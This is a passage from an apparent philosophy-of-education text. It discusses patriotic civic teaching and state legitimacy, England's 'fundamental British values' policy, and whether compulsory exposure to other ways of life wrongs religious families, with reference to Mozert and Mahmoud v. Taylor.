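The dispute also affects how much choice families should have over schools. Neufeld observes that philosophers who reject the collapse arguments, including Kyla Ebels-Duggan, generally favour more parental choice, because many different schools could teach what Rawls requires. But they also accept that a society threatened by instability, or segregated by race or class, may have to put children in common schools against their parents' wishes. Hannah's parents might then have less choice in a segregated city than in an integrated one,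 even if the state requires the same of citizens in both.

Accepting Callan's argument also would not settle what the state may force on anyone. In a note to his 1996 article, Callan separates the question of what common education liberal politics requires from the question of whether the state should coerce people who reject it. Even if Hannah must learn that Omar is honest to become the citizen Callan wants, her parents may still have a claim to keep her out of the lesson.

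## Patriotic teaching and manufactured consent

Suppose a pollster asks Ruth, at eighteen, whether her government has the right to rule, and she says yes. Her teachers have told her so since she was five. If she had grown up under a dictatorship with equally persuasive teachers, she might have said yes there too, in which case we could not learn from her answer which government had that right. This is a problem for a liberal state, which rests its right to rule on free consent. Callan and Rawls disagreed about how civic lessons affect a child's religion, but the lessons also affect how she will later judge the state. That problem arises even for a child with no religion whose parents are happy with her school.

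### Galston's heroes

Galston gave an unusually frank defence of patriotic teaching in *Liberal Purposes* (1991), before he wrote about pluralism. He argues from fairness that people who enjoy the benefits of a free state should do their share to keep it going, an argument Brighouse traces to Locke. The state may therefore teach children the virtues that keep it stable. His list includes a work ethic, obedience to the law, the ability to judge candidates for office, loyalty to the core principles of one's society, and courage, which he defines as willingness to fight and die for one's country.

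Galston admits that honest research will almost certainly support complicated, "revisionist" accounts of the great figures of American history. He still thinks that civic education needs "a nobler, moralizing history: a pantheon of heroes" who make the country's institutions seem legitimate and whom children can imitate. His argument is roughly this:

1. A free society needs citizens who accept its core commitments as binding.
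2. Few people come to accept them through rational inquiry, and few adults ever move beyond the kind of commitment they learned as children.
3. Schools must therefore win children over mainly by rhetoric.
4. Rigorous history is too complicated for this purpose, so schools should teach about heroes.

The second premise is plausible, since hardly anyone works out the case for free speech from first principles, but it does not support the conclusion by itself. Children learn nearly everything by trusting a teacher, and they can learn a true history that way as easily as a flattering one. The fourth step needs evidence that the true history would leave them with too little loyalty.

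Brighouse also thinks the plan is risky. Educated people would know the real history, and some would come to despise either the institutions or those fellow citizens who believe the stories. In a free country, any of them could use this knowledge to stir up anger during a crisis. That danger has grown since 1991, because pupils can now look up a hero on their phones during the lesson.

### Callan on sentimentality

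Callan also wants schools to teach patriotism, but he objects to Galston's kind, first in "Beyond Sentimental Civic Education" (1994) and again in *Creating Citizens*. By sentimentality he means emotion that people have not earned the right to feel, unlike emotions "we have paid for, so to speak, in thought and experience". Levisohn's *Young Patriots or Junior Historians* (2003) illustrates earned emotion with loyalty to one's family, which people earn by growing up in it. Nobody can know a whole country that way, so a patriot's loyalty depends partly on the story he tells himself about its past. If he has whitewashed that story, his loyalty only seems earned.

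Callan thinks sentimental patriots mostly rely on a "fiction of moral purity", in which the nation's heroes did no wrong. Suppose Anna Reyes, the civics teacher, tells her class that Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, and leaves out the people he enslaved. Callan describes three harms such a lesson can do. First, it can harm the pupils' historical imagination. Some Virginians of Jefferson's time freed the people they held, but the class will not ask what Jefferson rejected by not doing the same, or whether it still matters. Second, pupils who have learned to see one founder as pure find it harder to judge the others, or the institutions they built. Third, if the founders made no mistakes, anyone who wants to change their work starts to look like a traitor.

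Callan would have pupils ask what is best in their political tradition. They should read the past generously, trying to understand people in their own circumstances without hiding what those people did. Reyes could teach Jefferson's words alongside his slaveholding, then have the class read Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and used the principles of the Declaration of Independence to condemn the country for betraying them. A pupil might be proud of Douglass and of the tradition he appealed to. Her pride would depend on knowing about slavery, because without that knowledge she could not see what was admirable in Douglass's speech. Levisohn makes the same point about emancipation and the civil rights movement.

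Levisohn accepts Callan's method but thinks the real fault in heroic history is falsehood rather than purity, since a story in which the founders could do nothing right would be just as unearned. He also notes that Callan's harms depend partly on luck, because the values a hero rejected may have no relevance today. For Levisohn, the more basic harm is that false history damages pupils' ability to inquire into anything. This is a good correction, but a teacher could put together a heroic history in which every sentence is true. Levisohn would say that it still gets the overall direction of the story wrong. Callan's three harms are easier to spot in such a lesson than that error, because they can follow from omissions as well as lies.

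It is also unclear what standard pupils should use to decide what is best. One pupil may find the best of America in its widening of civil rights, another in the faith of its settlers. Pupils who judge the tradition by its own standards can't easily criticise those standards, but if they judge it by a general idea of justice, they may wonder why they should be attached to this country rather than to justice anywhere. Callan can answer that last worry fairly easily, because a woman who admires honesty in anybody may still be especially moved by her grandmother's.

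American arguments about patriotic lessons often involve the same choice between pride and criticism. Murphy (2013), in *Against Civic Schooling*, describes this split after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Conservatives wanted lessons on the nation's virtues, which liberals called jingoism, while liberals wanted pupils to consider why some people hated America, which conservatives called tolerating the intolerable. McClain and Fleming (2021) criticize the model of patriotic education in *The 1776 Report*, published by a commission that President Trump had set up, and argue that civic education must confront systemic racism. On Education Next's *The Education Exchange*, Paul Carrese defends a "reflective" patriotism. He takes the idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought in the 1830s that Americans combined an old-fashioned love of country with a reasoned attachment to self-government.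 This is close to Callan's position, but people who accept it can still disagree about how much lesson time to give slavery.

### Brighouse's argument from legitimacy

Levisohn concludes that universities can accommodate both hopeful and cynical historians, but that state schools need not make room for cynicism, because a liberal democracy has a right to promote its own survival. Brighouse's argument puts that right in doubt. A teacher who asks what is best in the nation's history is inviting pupils to look for reasons to be loyal, and she works for the state that will benefit from their loyalty. Brighouse's argument runs roughly as follows:

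1. A liberal state is legitimate only so far as its citizens' consent is free and authentic.
2. Consent is not free and authentic if the state simply caused it, by means that have nothing to do with whether its institutions deserve consent.
3. A state causes consent in this way when it teaches children to be loyal before they can judge it, and does not encourage them to examine that loyalty later.
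4. Such teaching therefore undermines the state's legitimacy, even if the state is just.

This counts most heavily against Galston. He says citizens should give up as much of their private conscience as is needed to protect everyone's freedom of conscience. But it is hard to trust their judgment of how much is needed, because the state shaped that judgment so that they would give some up. Teaching heroic history makes this worse, because people cannot give informed consent if their teachers have misled them.

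Gutmann's position is better because she wants pupils to learn to criticise. But she thinks some values have to come first, and that children must be repelled by bigotry before they can appreciate the reasons against it. Brighouse accepts this as a claim about psychology, but says that pupils should later examine the values they started with. As he reads Gutmann, she wants citizens to question orders that threaten the basic ideals of democracy, but does not encourage them to question the ideals themselves. One of her pupils might grow up to expose a corrupt governor without ever asking why majorities should rule. The pupil's critical skills would help the state survive without showing that it deserved her consent.

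This reading is slightly unfair to Gutmann, because her rule of nonrepression protects rational deliberation about different kinds of society, presumably including undemocratic ones. Brighouse can still argue that allowing pupils to question democracy is different from encouraging them to.

A state could not solve the problem by abolishing civics lessons. It would still set national holidays and publish official histories, and its courts would still protect people's rights, which teaches them to see themselves as people with rights and so makes them more inclined to support it. Brighouse therefore wants schools to give pupils the means to resist such influences. The autonomy curriculum provides some of them, but it does not cover how political institutions work, so he adds three subjects:

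- History as a social science. Pupils learn how their institutions work and how people designed and reformed them. They also learn how hard it is to establish the facts and to judge the motives of people in the past.
- Rival ideologies. Pupils in a capitalist country study socialist criticisms of inequality and property, and those in a socialist country study the case for capitalism. At least some of the ideologies must be nonliberal.
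- Political conflict. Pupils study how thinkers and politicians have dealt with disagreement, and teachers need not tell them which way was right.

Many adults will never use this knowledge because they are busy or uninterested. If legitimacy required everyone's reasoned consent, no state would be legitimate. Brighouse suggests treating legitimacy as a matter of degree that depends on how many barriers there are to free consent, rather than on how many people consent. A state might then be less legitimate with 95 per cent support from people taught heroic stories as children than with 70 per cent support from people who had Brighouse's lessons.

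Brighouse is uneasy about schools encouraging children to live autonomously, but he thinks legitimacy gives schools a reason to encourage them to criticize political institutions. On this view, Ruth's teachers should urge her to question the constitution but need not urge her to question her religion.

Even this curriculum may win consent that the state has not earned. Brighouse remarks that a citizen who knows the state taught her to criticise it may be less suspicious of its motives, and she might then support it without using what she learned. He could reply that a state's willingness to teach criticism of itself is a good reason to trust it, since bad governments rarely risk doing so. Whether it is a good reason depends on how well schools teach that criticism. Officials could choose weak versions of the rival ideologies, and pupils who had refuted them would trust the state more than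 they should.

In a later essay, *Civic Education in the Age of Trump* (2018), Brighouse argues that schools should teach attitudes and dispositions as well as knowledge and skills. Pupils should learn to give reasons, to take other people's reasons seriously, and to know when to defer to experts. He also wants teachers to guide pupils to normally reliable news sources. He counts the *New York Times* and the BBC among these, but not Fox News, and grants that some families will call this partisan. By the standard he set in 1998, schools would also have to encourage pupils to question this advice, because people judge their government largely by what they read about it.

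### Attachment before criticism

Callan answered Brighouse in "Liberal Legitimacy, Justice, and Civic Education" (2000). Defenders of civic education may reply that if a just state cannot last without it, justice matters more than legitimacy. Brighouse had considered this reply two years earlier and was sceptical, because it would make legitimacy much less important than liberals usually think. But he admitted that the reply is hard to judge without a theory of how the two values are related.

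The reply is convincing for some lessons. A six-year-old boy who learns not to torment a classmate because of her race loses no freedom he was entitled to, and the school doesn't need his consent to teach him this. But this lesson is about what he owes other people. He could learn it equally well in Canada or France, and it leaves him free to decide later what he thinks of the Senate. Justice gives schools much less reason to teach him that his country's institutions deserve his loyalty.

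Ian MacMullen defends teaching that kind of loyalty in *Civics Beyond Critics* (2015). According to Hippe's *Civics Beyond Social Science* (2016), MacMullen opposes what he calls the orthodox view, that schools may shape children's characters only around basic, universal moral values, to avoid weakening their critical autonomy. MacMullen thinks that if a society followed this view, its citizens would break the law too often, participate too little in politics, and support radical change too quickly.

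He argues that the orthodox view of obeying the law expects pupils to be geniuses and saints. People are good at persuading themselves that an inconvenient law is a bad one. He therefore thinks schools should teach a duty to obey that can give way to stronger duties, along with some trust that a law has good reasons behind it even when pupils can't see them. Schools should also make obedience a habit, so that breaking the law feels uncomfortable. He accepts that some people will then obey unjust laws they ought to resist.

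MacMullen wants people to have "civic identification", a sense that the country's political institutions are their own, so that they will take part in politics. Teachers can encourage it by saying "we" and "our country", and by showing pride when the country acts well and shame when it acts badly. He distinguishes this identification from patriotic love, which he considers too uncritical. His position is close to Callan's, since pupils can't be ashamed of things their teachers have hidden from them.

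He disagrees with Brighouse most about institutions. He thinks children in an established liberal democracy should mostly hear views that support its basic arrangements, such as Parliament in Britain or the presidency in the United States, while remaining free to criticise particular policies. British children would then grow up favouring a parliament and American children a president simply because of where they were born. This is a clear example of what concerns Brighouse, consent that has nothing to do with the merits of the institutions.

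MacMullen could reasonably answer that both systems work tolerably well and that replacing either would be disruptive and dangerous, so people have good reason to favour the one they have, much as drivers have good reason to keep to their country's side of the road. But a teacher could give pupils this reason openly and let them discuss it, so it does not justify keeping most of the opposing arguments from them. The answer also assumes that the existing institutions are fairly good. According to Hippe, MacMullen relies on this assumption when he supposes that a country's rules treat its members with roughly equal concern and respect. Governments that treat some of their people badly usually claim this too, and their teachers could use his methods just as easily.

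Hippe mainly objects that MacMullen offers no empirical evidence that his methods would work. Hippe cites the American psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research suggests that people obey the law when they think the authorities follow fair procedures. If so, a country with too much crime might do better to reform its police and courts than to train its children to obey. Tyler's research also suggests that most people think their system is fairer than it is, which is the opposite of the bias that worries MacMullen.

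### England's "fundamental British values"

Since 2014, England has required its schools to promote what the government calls "fundamental British values": democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance for people of different faiths and beliefs. Easton (2022), in *Teaching liberal values*, reports that some schools responded by holding a "pie week", or by having children dress up as the royal family or eat fish and chips in the playground under Union bunting. Callan would probably call this sentimental, though it is less dangerous than teaching a false history of the empire.

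Easton thinks these schools misunderstood the policy, which was mainly a response to terrorism. The list of values first appeared in a 2011 document from Prevent, the government's programme against terrorism and radicalisation, which defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values". In a speech that year, Prime Minister David Cameron blamed terrorism on ideology and called for "a much more active, muscular liberalism". By 2014 the government was also worried about pupils leaving to join ISIS in Syria, and about an alleged plot to take over schools in Birmingham and make them more Islamic. Ministers reasoned that extremist ideology causes terrorism, and that children who learn liberal values are better able to resist that ideology.

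Ofsted, the government's school inspectorate, checks whether schools comply and has lowered the ratings of several that did not. A bad rating can drive parents away, and the government may force the school to become an academy, which makes it easier for officials to intervene. Inspectors apparently marked down one private Orthodox Jewish school because it did not teach about homosexuality and gender reassignment.

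Easton considers two liberal defences of the policy. Comprehensive liberals can say that the values are true and that children will live better with them. This defence may fail to respect citizens who reasonably disagree, among them conservative Muslims, who already felt stigmatised and were the policy's main target. Political liberals can argue more modestly that everyone wants tolerant neighbours and protection from violence, so the state can promote these values without saying which religion is true. Jonathan Quong, a political liberal, thinks the state may act to stop illiberal beliefs from spreading among children even when nobody expects the believers to act on them.

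Easton argues that schools often go beyond what this second defence allows. The government's guidance says pupils should learn to appreciate other cultures, and one textbook for eleven- to fourteen-year-olds explains tolerance as "not being prejudiced". A Muslim who thinks any attentive person will recognise the Qur'an as God's final revelation may disapprove of people who ignore it but leave them alone. He has the tolerance a shared society needs without meeting the textbook's definition. The same is true of Ruth's cousin Hannah, who believes atheists are suppressing what they know about God. Easton suggests that a "thin" comprehensive liberalism might justify teaching more than political liberalism can.

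Ofsted's 2019 inspection framework is the clearest case of Brighouse's problem. It told inspectors to assess pupils' "acceptance of and engagement with" the values. A sixteen-year-old might give the best arguments for and against democracy and conclude that religious scholars would govern better. Brighouse would consider her a success if she had reasoned well, but an inspector could hold her conclusion against the school, so her teachers have a motive to keep her quiet. If inspectors assessed whether pupils understood the values rather than whether they accepted them, the school could teach the same lessons without that motive.

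The values are mostly general principles of justice, so the reply from justice defends much of the policy. The word "British" is harder to defend. Some teachers thought the label excluded people, and it could lead a school to present individual liberty as a national achievement without mentioning the people Britain enslaved.

### Whether the lessons work

Galston's proposal and Brighouse's complaint both assume that lessons in loyalty can change what children believe. If such lessons have no effect, teaching children about Galston's heroes is a waste of time, and schools pose less of a threat to free consent. *Tug of War*, a shorter version of Murphy's case in Education Next, calls attempts to instil civic values in schools "at best ineffective" and says they often undermine the moral purpose schools already have. The studies Gutmann cites on conventional civics courses also suggest that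 such teaching has little effect, though they measured political interest and knowledge rather than loyalty.

There is little evidence of how the British policy has affected loyalty. Easton cites research by Carol Vincent suggesting that schools most often relabelled what they were already doing, in which case the policy may have changed few pupils' minds. Busher and colleagues surveyed 225 school and college staff about the Prevent duty, a related but separate requirement. Half thought it had made Muslim students more likely to feel stigmatised, as did 76 per cent of black and minority ethnic staff. These are adults' impressions, but if they are right, the wider campaign may have alienated some of the pupils it was supposed to win over.

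Better evidence that lessons can change political loyalties comes from China, which introduced a new school curriculum between 2004 and 2010. Provinces adopted it in different years, so students of nearly the same age had used different textbooks. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Those who had studied the new curriculum had a more favourable view of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The students attended an elite university in a country that censors its press. Pupils in England or America hear far more criticism of their government outside school, which may weaken the effect of their lessons.

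## Whether compulsory exposure to other ways of life wrongs religious families

Brighouse worries about schools that win children's loyalty for the state. Many religious parents complain about lessons that look much milder, in which a teacher describes how other people live without asking for loyalty to anything. School boards usually answer that such lessons only expose children to ideas. But "exposure" can mean several kinds of lesson, and a family may have good reason to object to only some of them.

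### Mentioning, explaining, endorsing and requiring

A school can do at least four things with a view that a pupil's parents reject. Suppose the view is atheism and the pupil is Ruth:

- Mention: the teacher tells the class that some people do not believe in God.
- Sympathetic explanation: the class reads an atheist's account of her life and works out why she finds it a good one.
- Endorsement: the teacher, or a book she has chosen, presents the atheist as right.
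- Required affirmation: pupils must say or write that there is no God, and the school punishes those who refuse.

Galston's conditions for leaving a community require at least that children be told other ways of life exist. Callan wants every child to have those ways of life explained sympathetically at some stage, and hardly any liberal would defend making a child deny God. In practice, most disputes are about endorsement, which can be hard to tell from sympathetic explanation. For example, a story in which everyone who lives a certain way ends up happy can endorse that way of life even if the teacher doesn't comment on it.

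The Holt readers in *Mozert* contained some of each of the first three. The witches' chant from *Macbeth* mentions witchcraft without making it attractive. In a passage from Anne Frank's diary, Anne urges her friend Peter to find some religion, without insisting on any particular one. The families had reason to object to this, because a girl whom readers admire is recommending a view the families think false. The biographies of successful women more or less endorsed careers outside the home. Tennessee also required its schools to provide "character education" that would help pupils develop "positive values", which makes it hard to believe the superintendent's claim that the books and teachers promoted no particular value.

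Nobody produced evidence that children were required to affirm the ideas in the stories. One or two teachers either excused a child from reading them or wrote on the worksheet that the child did not have to believe them.

Sorting lessons one at a time misses part of Vicki Frost's complaint. She testified that she could accept an occasional reference to pacifism or to children rebelling against their parents, but that the repetition burdened her family. A school that assigns a hundred sympathetic stories about other people's lives, and none about a life like hers, could endorse something that it would not endorse by assigning any one of them.

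### The court's line

Judge Lively's opinion for the Sixth Circuit in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987) draws the constitutional line at requiring people to affirm or do something. He compared the families with a woman who lost her unemployment benefits because she would not work on her Sabbath. The government wronged her by penalising her for this, but would not have done so by telling her that other people work on Saturdays. Similarly, he reasoned, West Virginia could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag, but it could teach them what the salute meant.

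Lively also said there might have been compulsion if a school had disciplined a child for disputing a story, or made a child do more than read and discuss it. The county could not have required pupils to believe, or to say they believed, that "all religions are merely different roads to God". Frost thought the readers taught that, and said her family could not accept other religions "on an equal basis with ours". Lively replied that schools may teach "a civil tolerance, not a religious one". Civil tolerance means living and letting live, which people can do while thinking their neighbours' religion is false. This is close to Galston's idea of tolerance, although he thought the county should have accommodated the families.

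Lively's distinction works well for a fourteen-year-old with convictions of her own, who can listen to a story and then give the biblical answer. It works less well for a six-year-old who is still acquiring convictions, because a lesson can influence which beliefs she forms without compelling her to give any up.

### Stolzenberg on what exposure does to a faith

Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, argues that the courts confused the complaint that the state makes a believer act against her faith with parents' complaint that it interferes with how their child's faith takes shape. Lively answered the first complaint, but the families were mainly making the second. Stolzenberg thinks they objected to evenhandedness itself, which the county had offered as its defence.

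Her argument is roughly this:

1. A lesson that presents many beliefs impartially treats each of them as one view among others.
2. A child who learns to see her parents' faith in this way may keep every belief they taught her.
3. She no longer holds those beliefs as she did before, because a faith that knows of no alternatives differs from one that does.
4. Exposure can therefore change a faith even when no child abandons it.

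Something similar happens to a girl from a remote valley who learns that she has an accent. She speaks just as before, but she can no longer think of her speech as simply the way people talk.

Stolzenberg thinks that liberals and their main rivals all lack a good answer to the families, because each school of thought treats religious beliefs as subjective, but she does not conclude that the families should have won. The poem in her title, which Judge Boggs had quoted in *Mozert*, shows the difficulty. In it, a man draws a circle to shut out a heretic, and the heretic and Love draw a larger one that takes the man in. For Boggs, letting the children skip the readers while staying in school would have been the larger circle. Stolzenberg points out that the board could say the same about its own rule, which kept every child in one reading class and prepared them all for a shared society.

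The third premise is hard to deny, but it is less clear that parents have a right to keep a child unaware of alternatives to the family's faith. The Tennessee families were not trying to do this. Frost would have let the schools teach her children about other religions, as long as someone corrected any detailed or profound account that threatened their own. Members of the families' churches, and even some of their pastors, disagreed with the lawsuit, so the children could have learned about religious disagreement at church.

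The first premise also depends on how the teacher explains disagreement. She might tell the class that religion is a matter of opinion, like a favourite colour. Or she might say that Christians and Muslims make conflicting claims about Jesus, that the claims cannot all be true, and that people have cared enough about the answer to die for it. Only the first explanation implies that Ruth's parents are wrong to think religion is about truth. The second also makes her aware that other people disagree, but the state did not cause that disagreement.

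### Macedo: a burden that citizenship justifies

Stephen Macedo grants the families much of what Lively denied them. In "Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism" (1995), he accepts that the readers made it harder for these parents to pass on their faith. He still thinks the county was right. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Children will grow up to share political power with people of many faiths.
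2. To use it well, they need to know something about those people and be able to reason with them.
3. Lessons that teach this are harder on some religions than on others, but the state does not owe every religion an equal chance of surviving.
4. Parents can therefore reasonably be asked to give up some control over their children's education for the sake of this common effort.

Macedo admits that some people lose by these lessons, which is more honest than calling the lessons mere exposure. His reply also means the county has to show that citizenship requires these particular lessons. The appeal to citizenship supports teaching children about other people's beliefs, but it does not obviously support using one series of readers in all eight grades with no exceptions. The families agreed that their children needed critical reading and asked that they learn it from another book. In his separate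 opinion in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, Boggs remarked that the board would surely have presented evidence of harm from the earlier exemptions if it had any.

The results also count against the county. Most of the children left its schools, and those who went to church schools or learned at home no longer had to follow any set curriculum, so they may have learned less about their fellow citizens than they would have with an exemption. Macedo could answer that the state should require civic lessons in those schools too, and that a board that excuses seven families may have to excuse hundreds more. The second point is a good reason to limit exemptions, but it is weaker if few families ask for one.

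### Burtt: the case for shielding a child early

Macedo sets the parents' wishes against the needs of citizens. Shelley Burtt, who defended religious parents in "Religious Parents, Secular Schools" (1994), thinks liberals too readily assume that the child's own interests favour the school.

Burtt argues that children need consistent messages from the adults who raise them. A six-year-old boy whose mother and teacher disagree about right and wrong may conclude that neither of them knows, or that he can do as he likes, rather than think carefully about it. Burtt also argues that exposure closes off a future for the child as well as opening others, because some religious lives are open only to people whose parents shielded them early. A woman who converts at thirty can believe everything that a lifelong member of a strict community believes, but she may never find modesty or obedience as natural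 as someone who grew up with nothing else does.

Brighouse's instrumental argument provides a reply. Parents who shield a child from other ways of life are betting that she will be able to endorse the one they chose for her. If she can, she gains a kind of faith that early exposure might have prevented. If she turns out to be gay in a community that condemns it, or cannot believe, she may have no life she can endorse and no idea how to look for one. Nobody can tell in advance whether she will be able to endorse her parents' way of life. Brighouse would rather risk the loss of that kind of faith than risk leaving a child with no good life, especially since a child who has learned about alternatives can still be devout. He adds in *On Education* (2006) that some discontinuity between home and school can itself help a child become autonomous.

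Brighouse has the better argument about what the worst outcome is, though Burtt could say that Brighouse has no evidence of how often it happens. They disagree less once the child's age is considered. The need for consistency is most plausible for small children, and Brighouse wants each part of his curriculum taught only to children old enough to understand it. A school could avoid contested religious questions with five-year-olds and require fourteen-year-olds to study them. This would not satisfy a community that thinks fourteen is the most dangerous age, as the Amish did.

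### What schooling does to faith and tolerance

Stolzenberg, Macedo and Burtt all assume that lessons change children. Stolzenberg cites a 1983 article by the law professor Tyll van Geel, who reviewed the evidence and concluded that schools had little effect on pupils' political beliefs. If he was right, the parents had little reason to fear the readers, and the county would have gained little by using them. Stolzenberg answers that schools may promote a value without making anyone's attachment to it unshakeable. She also notes that the studies did not measure the change she cares about, from holding a belief to seeing it as one among several.

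Another difficulty is that people who stay in school longer differ from those who leave, so comparing the two groups does not show the effect of schooling. Economists have avoided this problem by studying laws that made some children stay longer than others of nearly the same age. In *The Effect of Education on Religion* (2014), Daniel Hungerman used changes in Canadian school-leaving laws to estimate that an extra year of schooling made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. Resul Cesur and Naci Mocan studied Turkey's 1997 reform, which raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. The extra secular schooling made women less likely to call themselves religious or to wear a headscarf, but had no statistically significant effect on men's religiosity.

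These studies support the parents' belief that school can weaken religion, but they do not show that lessons about other ways of life are responsible. A longer education also changes whom people meet and what they can earn, though Cesur and Mocan found no sign that jobs or moving to a city explained their result. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2024), by Benjamin Arold, came closer to testing the effect of lesson content. Arold compared American pupils who attended school just before and just after their states changed how fully science standards covered evolution. Fuller coverage made people more likely to accept evolution as adults, but it did not make them less religious. Evolution was one of Frost's categories, so on this point the evidence is against her, but Arold did not test the effect of a whole series of readers on a six-year-old.

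There is less evidence that exposure increases tolerance. In Arkansas, Jay Greene, Brian Kisida and Daniel Bowen used a lottery to decide which school groups would tour a new art museum first. They reported in *The Educational Value of Field Trips* (2014) that the tour raised pupils' tolerance by 7 per cent of a standard deviation, and by 13 per cent among rural pupils. The effects are small, but the tour lasted only part of a day. Random assignment makes the result fairly trustworthy, though pupils' willingness to let a museum show offensive art may not extend to accepting an atheist as a neighbour.

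A more relevant study comes from Modesto, California, which requires ninth-graders to take a course on world religions. For *Learning About World Religions in Public Schools* (2006), Emile Lester and Patrick Roberts surveyed pupils before and after the course. The pupils generally kept their own beliefs, but they became more willing to support the rights of other religious groups and more likely to think that the major religions share the same basic moral values. Macedo could cite the increased support for rights. The belief in shared moral values would have worried Frost, since it is close to the idea that all religions are roads to God. It also suggests that Stolzenberg was right to look for changes in how people hold a faith as well as in whether they keep it.

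### Mahmoud v. Taylor

In the 2022–2023 school year, Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters into English lessons for children aged about five to eleven. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the books. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince finds none of the ladies he meets suitable and marries the knight who helped him fight a dragon, while the whole kingdom cheers. *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* is about a girl whose favourite uncle is marrying his boyfriend. In *Born Ready*, a child everyone has treated as a girl tells his mother that he is a boy. His brother objects that you have to be born a boy, and their mother replies, "Not everything needs to make sense. This is about love."

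At first, schools told parents when a teacher would read the books and excused children whose parents objected. In March 2023, the board announced that it would end both practices. It said that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes, and that pupils might feel stigmatised if classmates left the room whenever a gay character appeared. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition asking the board to restore the exemptions, and Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents were among those who sued.

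One pupil asked the board to let students opt out of books that went against their religious beliefs. According to a news report that Justice Alito cites, a board member later wondered how far the pupil was "parroting dogma" learned from parents. Callan would take that possibility seriously, but he would want some evidence of servility beyond a child's agreement with her parents.

The Court ruled for the parents by six votes to three. Alito argued that the county had done more than expose children to ideas. He thought the stories were "unmistakably normative" because they presented some views as things to celebrate and others as things to reject. The board also expected teachers to use the books and gave them suggested replies to pupils. If a child said that a character could not be a boy because he was born a girl, the suggested reply was "That comment is hurtful." Alito added that children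 so young are likely to trust their teachers and to miss the difference between what many people approve of and what is right.

Lively had relied on the families' freedom to use other schools. Alito rejected this argument because many private elementary schools in the county cost $10,000 or more a year, and parents who simply keep a child at home can be fined or jailed. The mother of one girl with Down syndrome expected to spend at least $25,000 a year to replace the services her daughter had received in public school.

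### What each side relies on

Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, used Lively's distinction. The board had said in its policy that nobody would ask pupils to change how they felt about gender or sexuality, and the parents had no evidence that any teacher had done so. She quoted a different part of the guidance, which fits Lively's description of civil tolerance. If a child said that her religion forbade being gay, the teacher could reply that not everyone believed that, and that we need not "understand or support a person's identity" to treat the person with respect.

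Both justices quoted the same guidance, which told teachers to teach civil tolerance in one reply and to endorse a disputed view in another. It also told them to say that two men who love each other can decide to get married. This has been the law in America since 2015, so a religious family has little ground for complaint if a teacher mentions it. The family has stronger ground if a teacher tells a five-year-old that her comment is hurtful when she has only repeated what her church teaches.

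The books also differ. Sotomayor pointed out that the girl in *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* is upset because she fears losing time with her uncle, not because he is marrying a man. *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* does little more than mention a gay couple approvingly, while in *Born Ready* a character who disagrees is corrected. The Court's order covered all five books and "any other similar book".

Alito's distinction between neutral and normative presentation resembles Hand's distinction between non-directive and directive teaching. Alito's concern with a child's religious development is close to Stolzenberg's second complaint, and his emphasis on age fits Burtt's view. Sotomayor combined Lively's position with a civic argument like Macedo's. She thought practice in living in a multicultural society was essential to the nation's civic life.

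The case did not really test Macedo's argument, because the board defended its rule mainly by appealing to orderly classrooms and the risk of stigma. Alito replied that the board already excused pupils from sex education without apparent trouble, and that it could not protect one group from stigma by stigmatising another. The first reply is good, but the second treats two different harms as the same. A child who leaves the room at her parents' request is in a different position from a child with two mothers who watches classmates leave to avoid a story about a family like hers. Gutmann's principle of nondiscrimination gives the school a reason to protect the second child, though the school might do so by changing how pupils leave rather than by forbidding them to leave.

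### Whether the ruling has a limit

Sotomayor's main objection was that the majority's rule could apply to almost anything. Children's books may offend some believers by favouring patriotism, interfaith marriage or eating meat. She cited the *Mozert* families' objection to biographies of women, and asked about a picture book that tells girls they can do anything. She also expected schools with little money to drop such books rather than track objections or risk a lawsuit.

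Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, reads the ruling more narrowly. She thinks it depended on the combination of very young children, books with a moral message, and a board that allowed no opt-outs. But Sotomayor's example of a picture book about successful women also meets all three conditions if it is read to six-year-olds who may not leave. The majority said courts must look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a principal no guidance on this book.

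Macedo's approach suggests a limit that the majority did not adopt. A school may endorse what citizens owe one another, including a woman's equal right to be a scientist or a senator, even if some parents reject it. It needs a much better reason to endorse a view about how a woman should live, such as that a career is better than staying at home. Most stories about women scientists can teach that women have this right without teaching that a career is better. By this standard, the county could teach that gay classmates and their parents deserve respect, and that the law lets gay couples marry. Teaching small children that their religion's view of sex and gender was hurtful would have been harder to justify.

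The majority could also say that a limit matters less because an opt-out is a modest remedy that leaves the lesson in place for everyone else. That is true when few families opt out, but many did in Montgomery County, and a teacher may choose another book if half the class would have to leave.

The Maryland case ended in February 2026. Deseret News (2026) reports that the county agreed to pay the parents $1.5 million. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), the final judgment requires the schools to email parents descriptions of materials on family life and human sexuality before each marking period and to let them withdraw their children. The parents' lead lawyer said in a statement quoted by K-12 Dive that the settlement ensured that parents have "the final say in how their children are raised". But the board still chooses the books, so the settlement does not give parents the final say,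 and Gutmann argues that no one should have it. The settlement binds no other district, but some have begun to revisit their own policies.

Later disputes are testing how far the ruling extends. CBN's *Judge Rules in Favor of Christian Dad Seeking to Protect His Son*, which relies on a religious legal group's account, describes a preliminary injunction for the father of a kindergartner in Lexington, Massachusetts. He objected to ten books, including *Prince & Knight*. The school had also shown his son a video of *Families, Families, Families!*, in which some cartoon animals have same-sex parents. Christianity Daily's *California Parents Sue School District Over LGBT Lessons After Supreme Court Ruling* reports that a couple sued the Sunnyvale School District in California in June 2026, alleging that it had refused them notice and opt-outs.

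The cartoon animals seem to be little more than a mention that such families exist. If courts let parents withdraw children of any age from lessons that only mention other ways of life, as well as from lessons that endorse them, some children will not learn at school even the basic facts about other lives that Galston thinks they need if they are to leave the one they were raised in.

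## Common schools or a choice of schools

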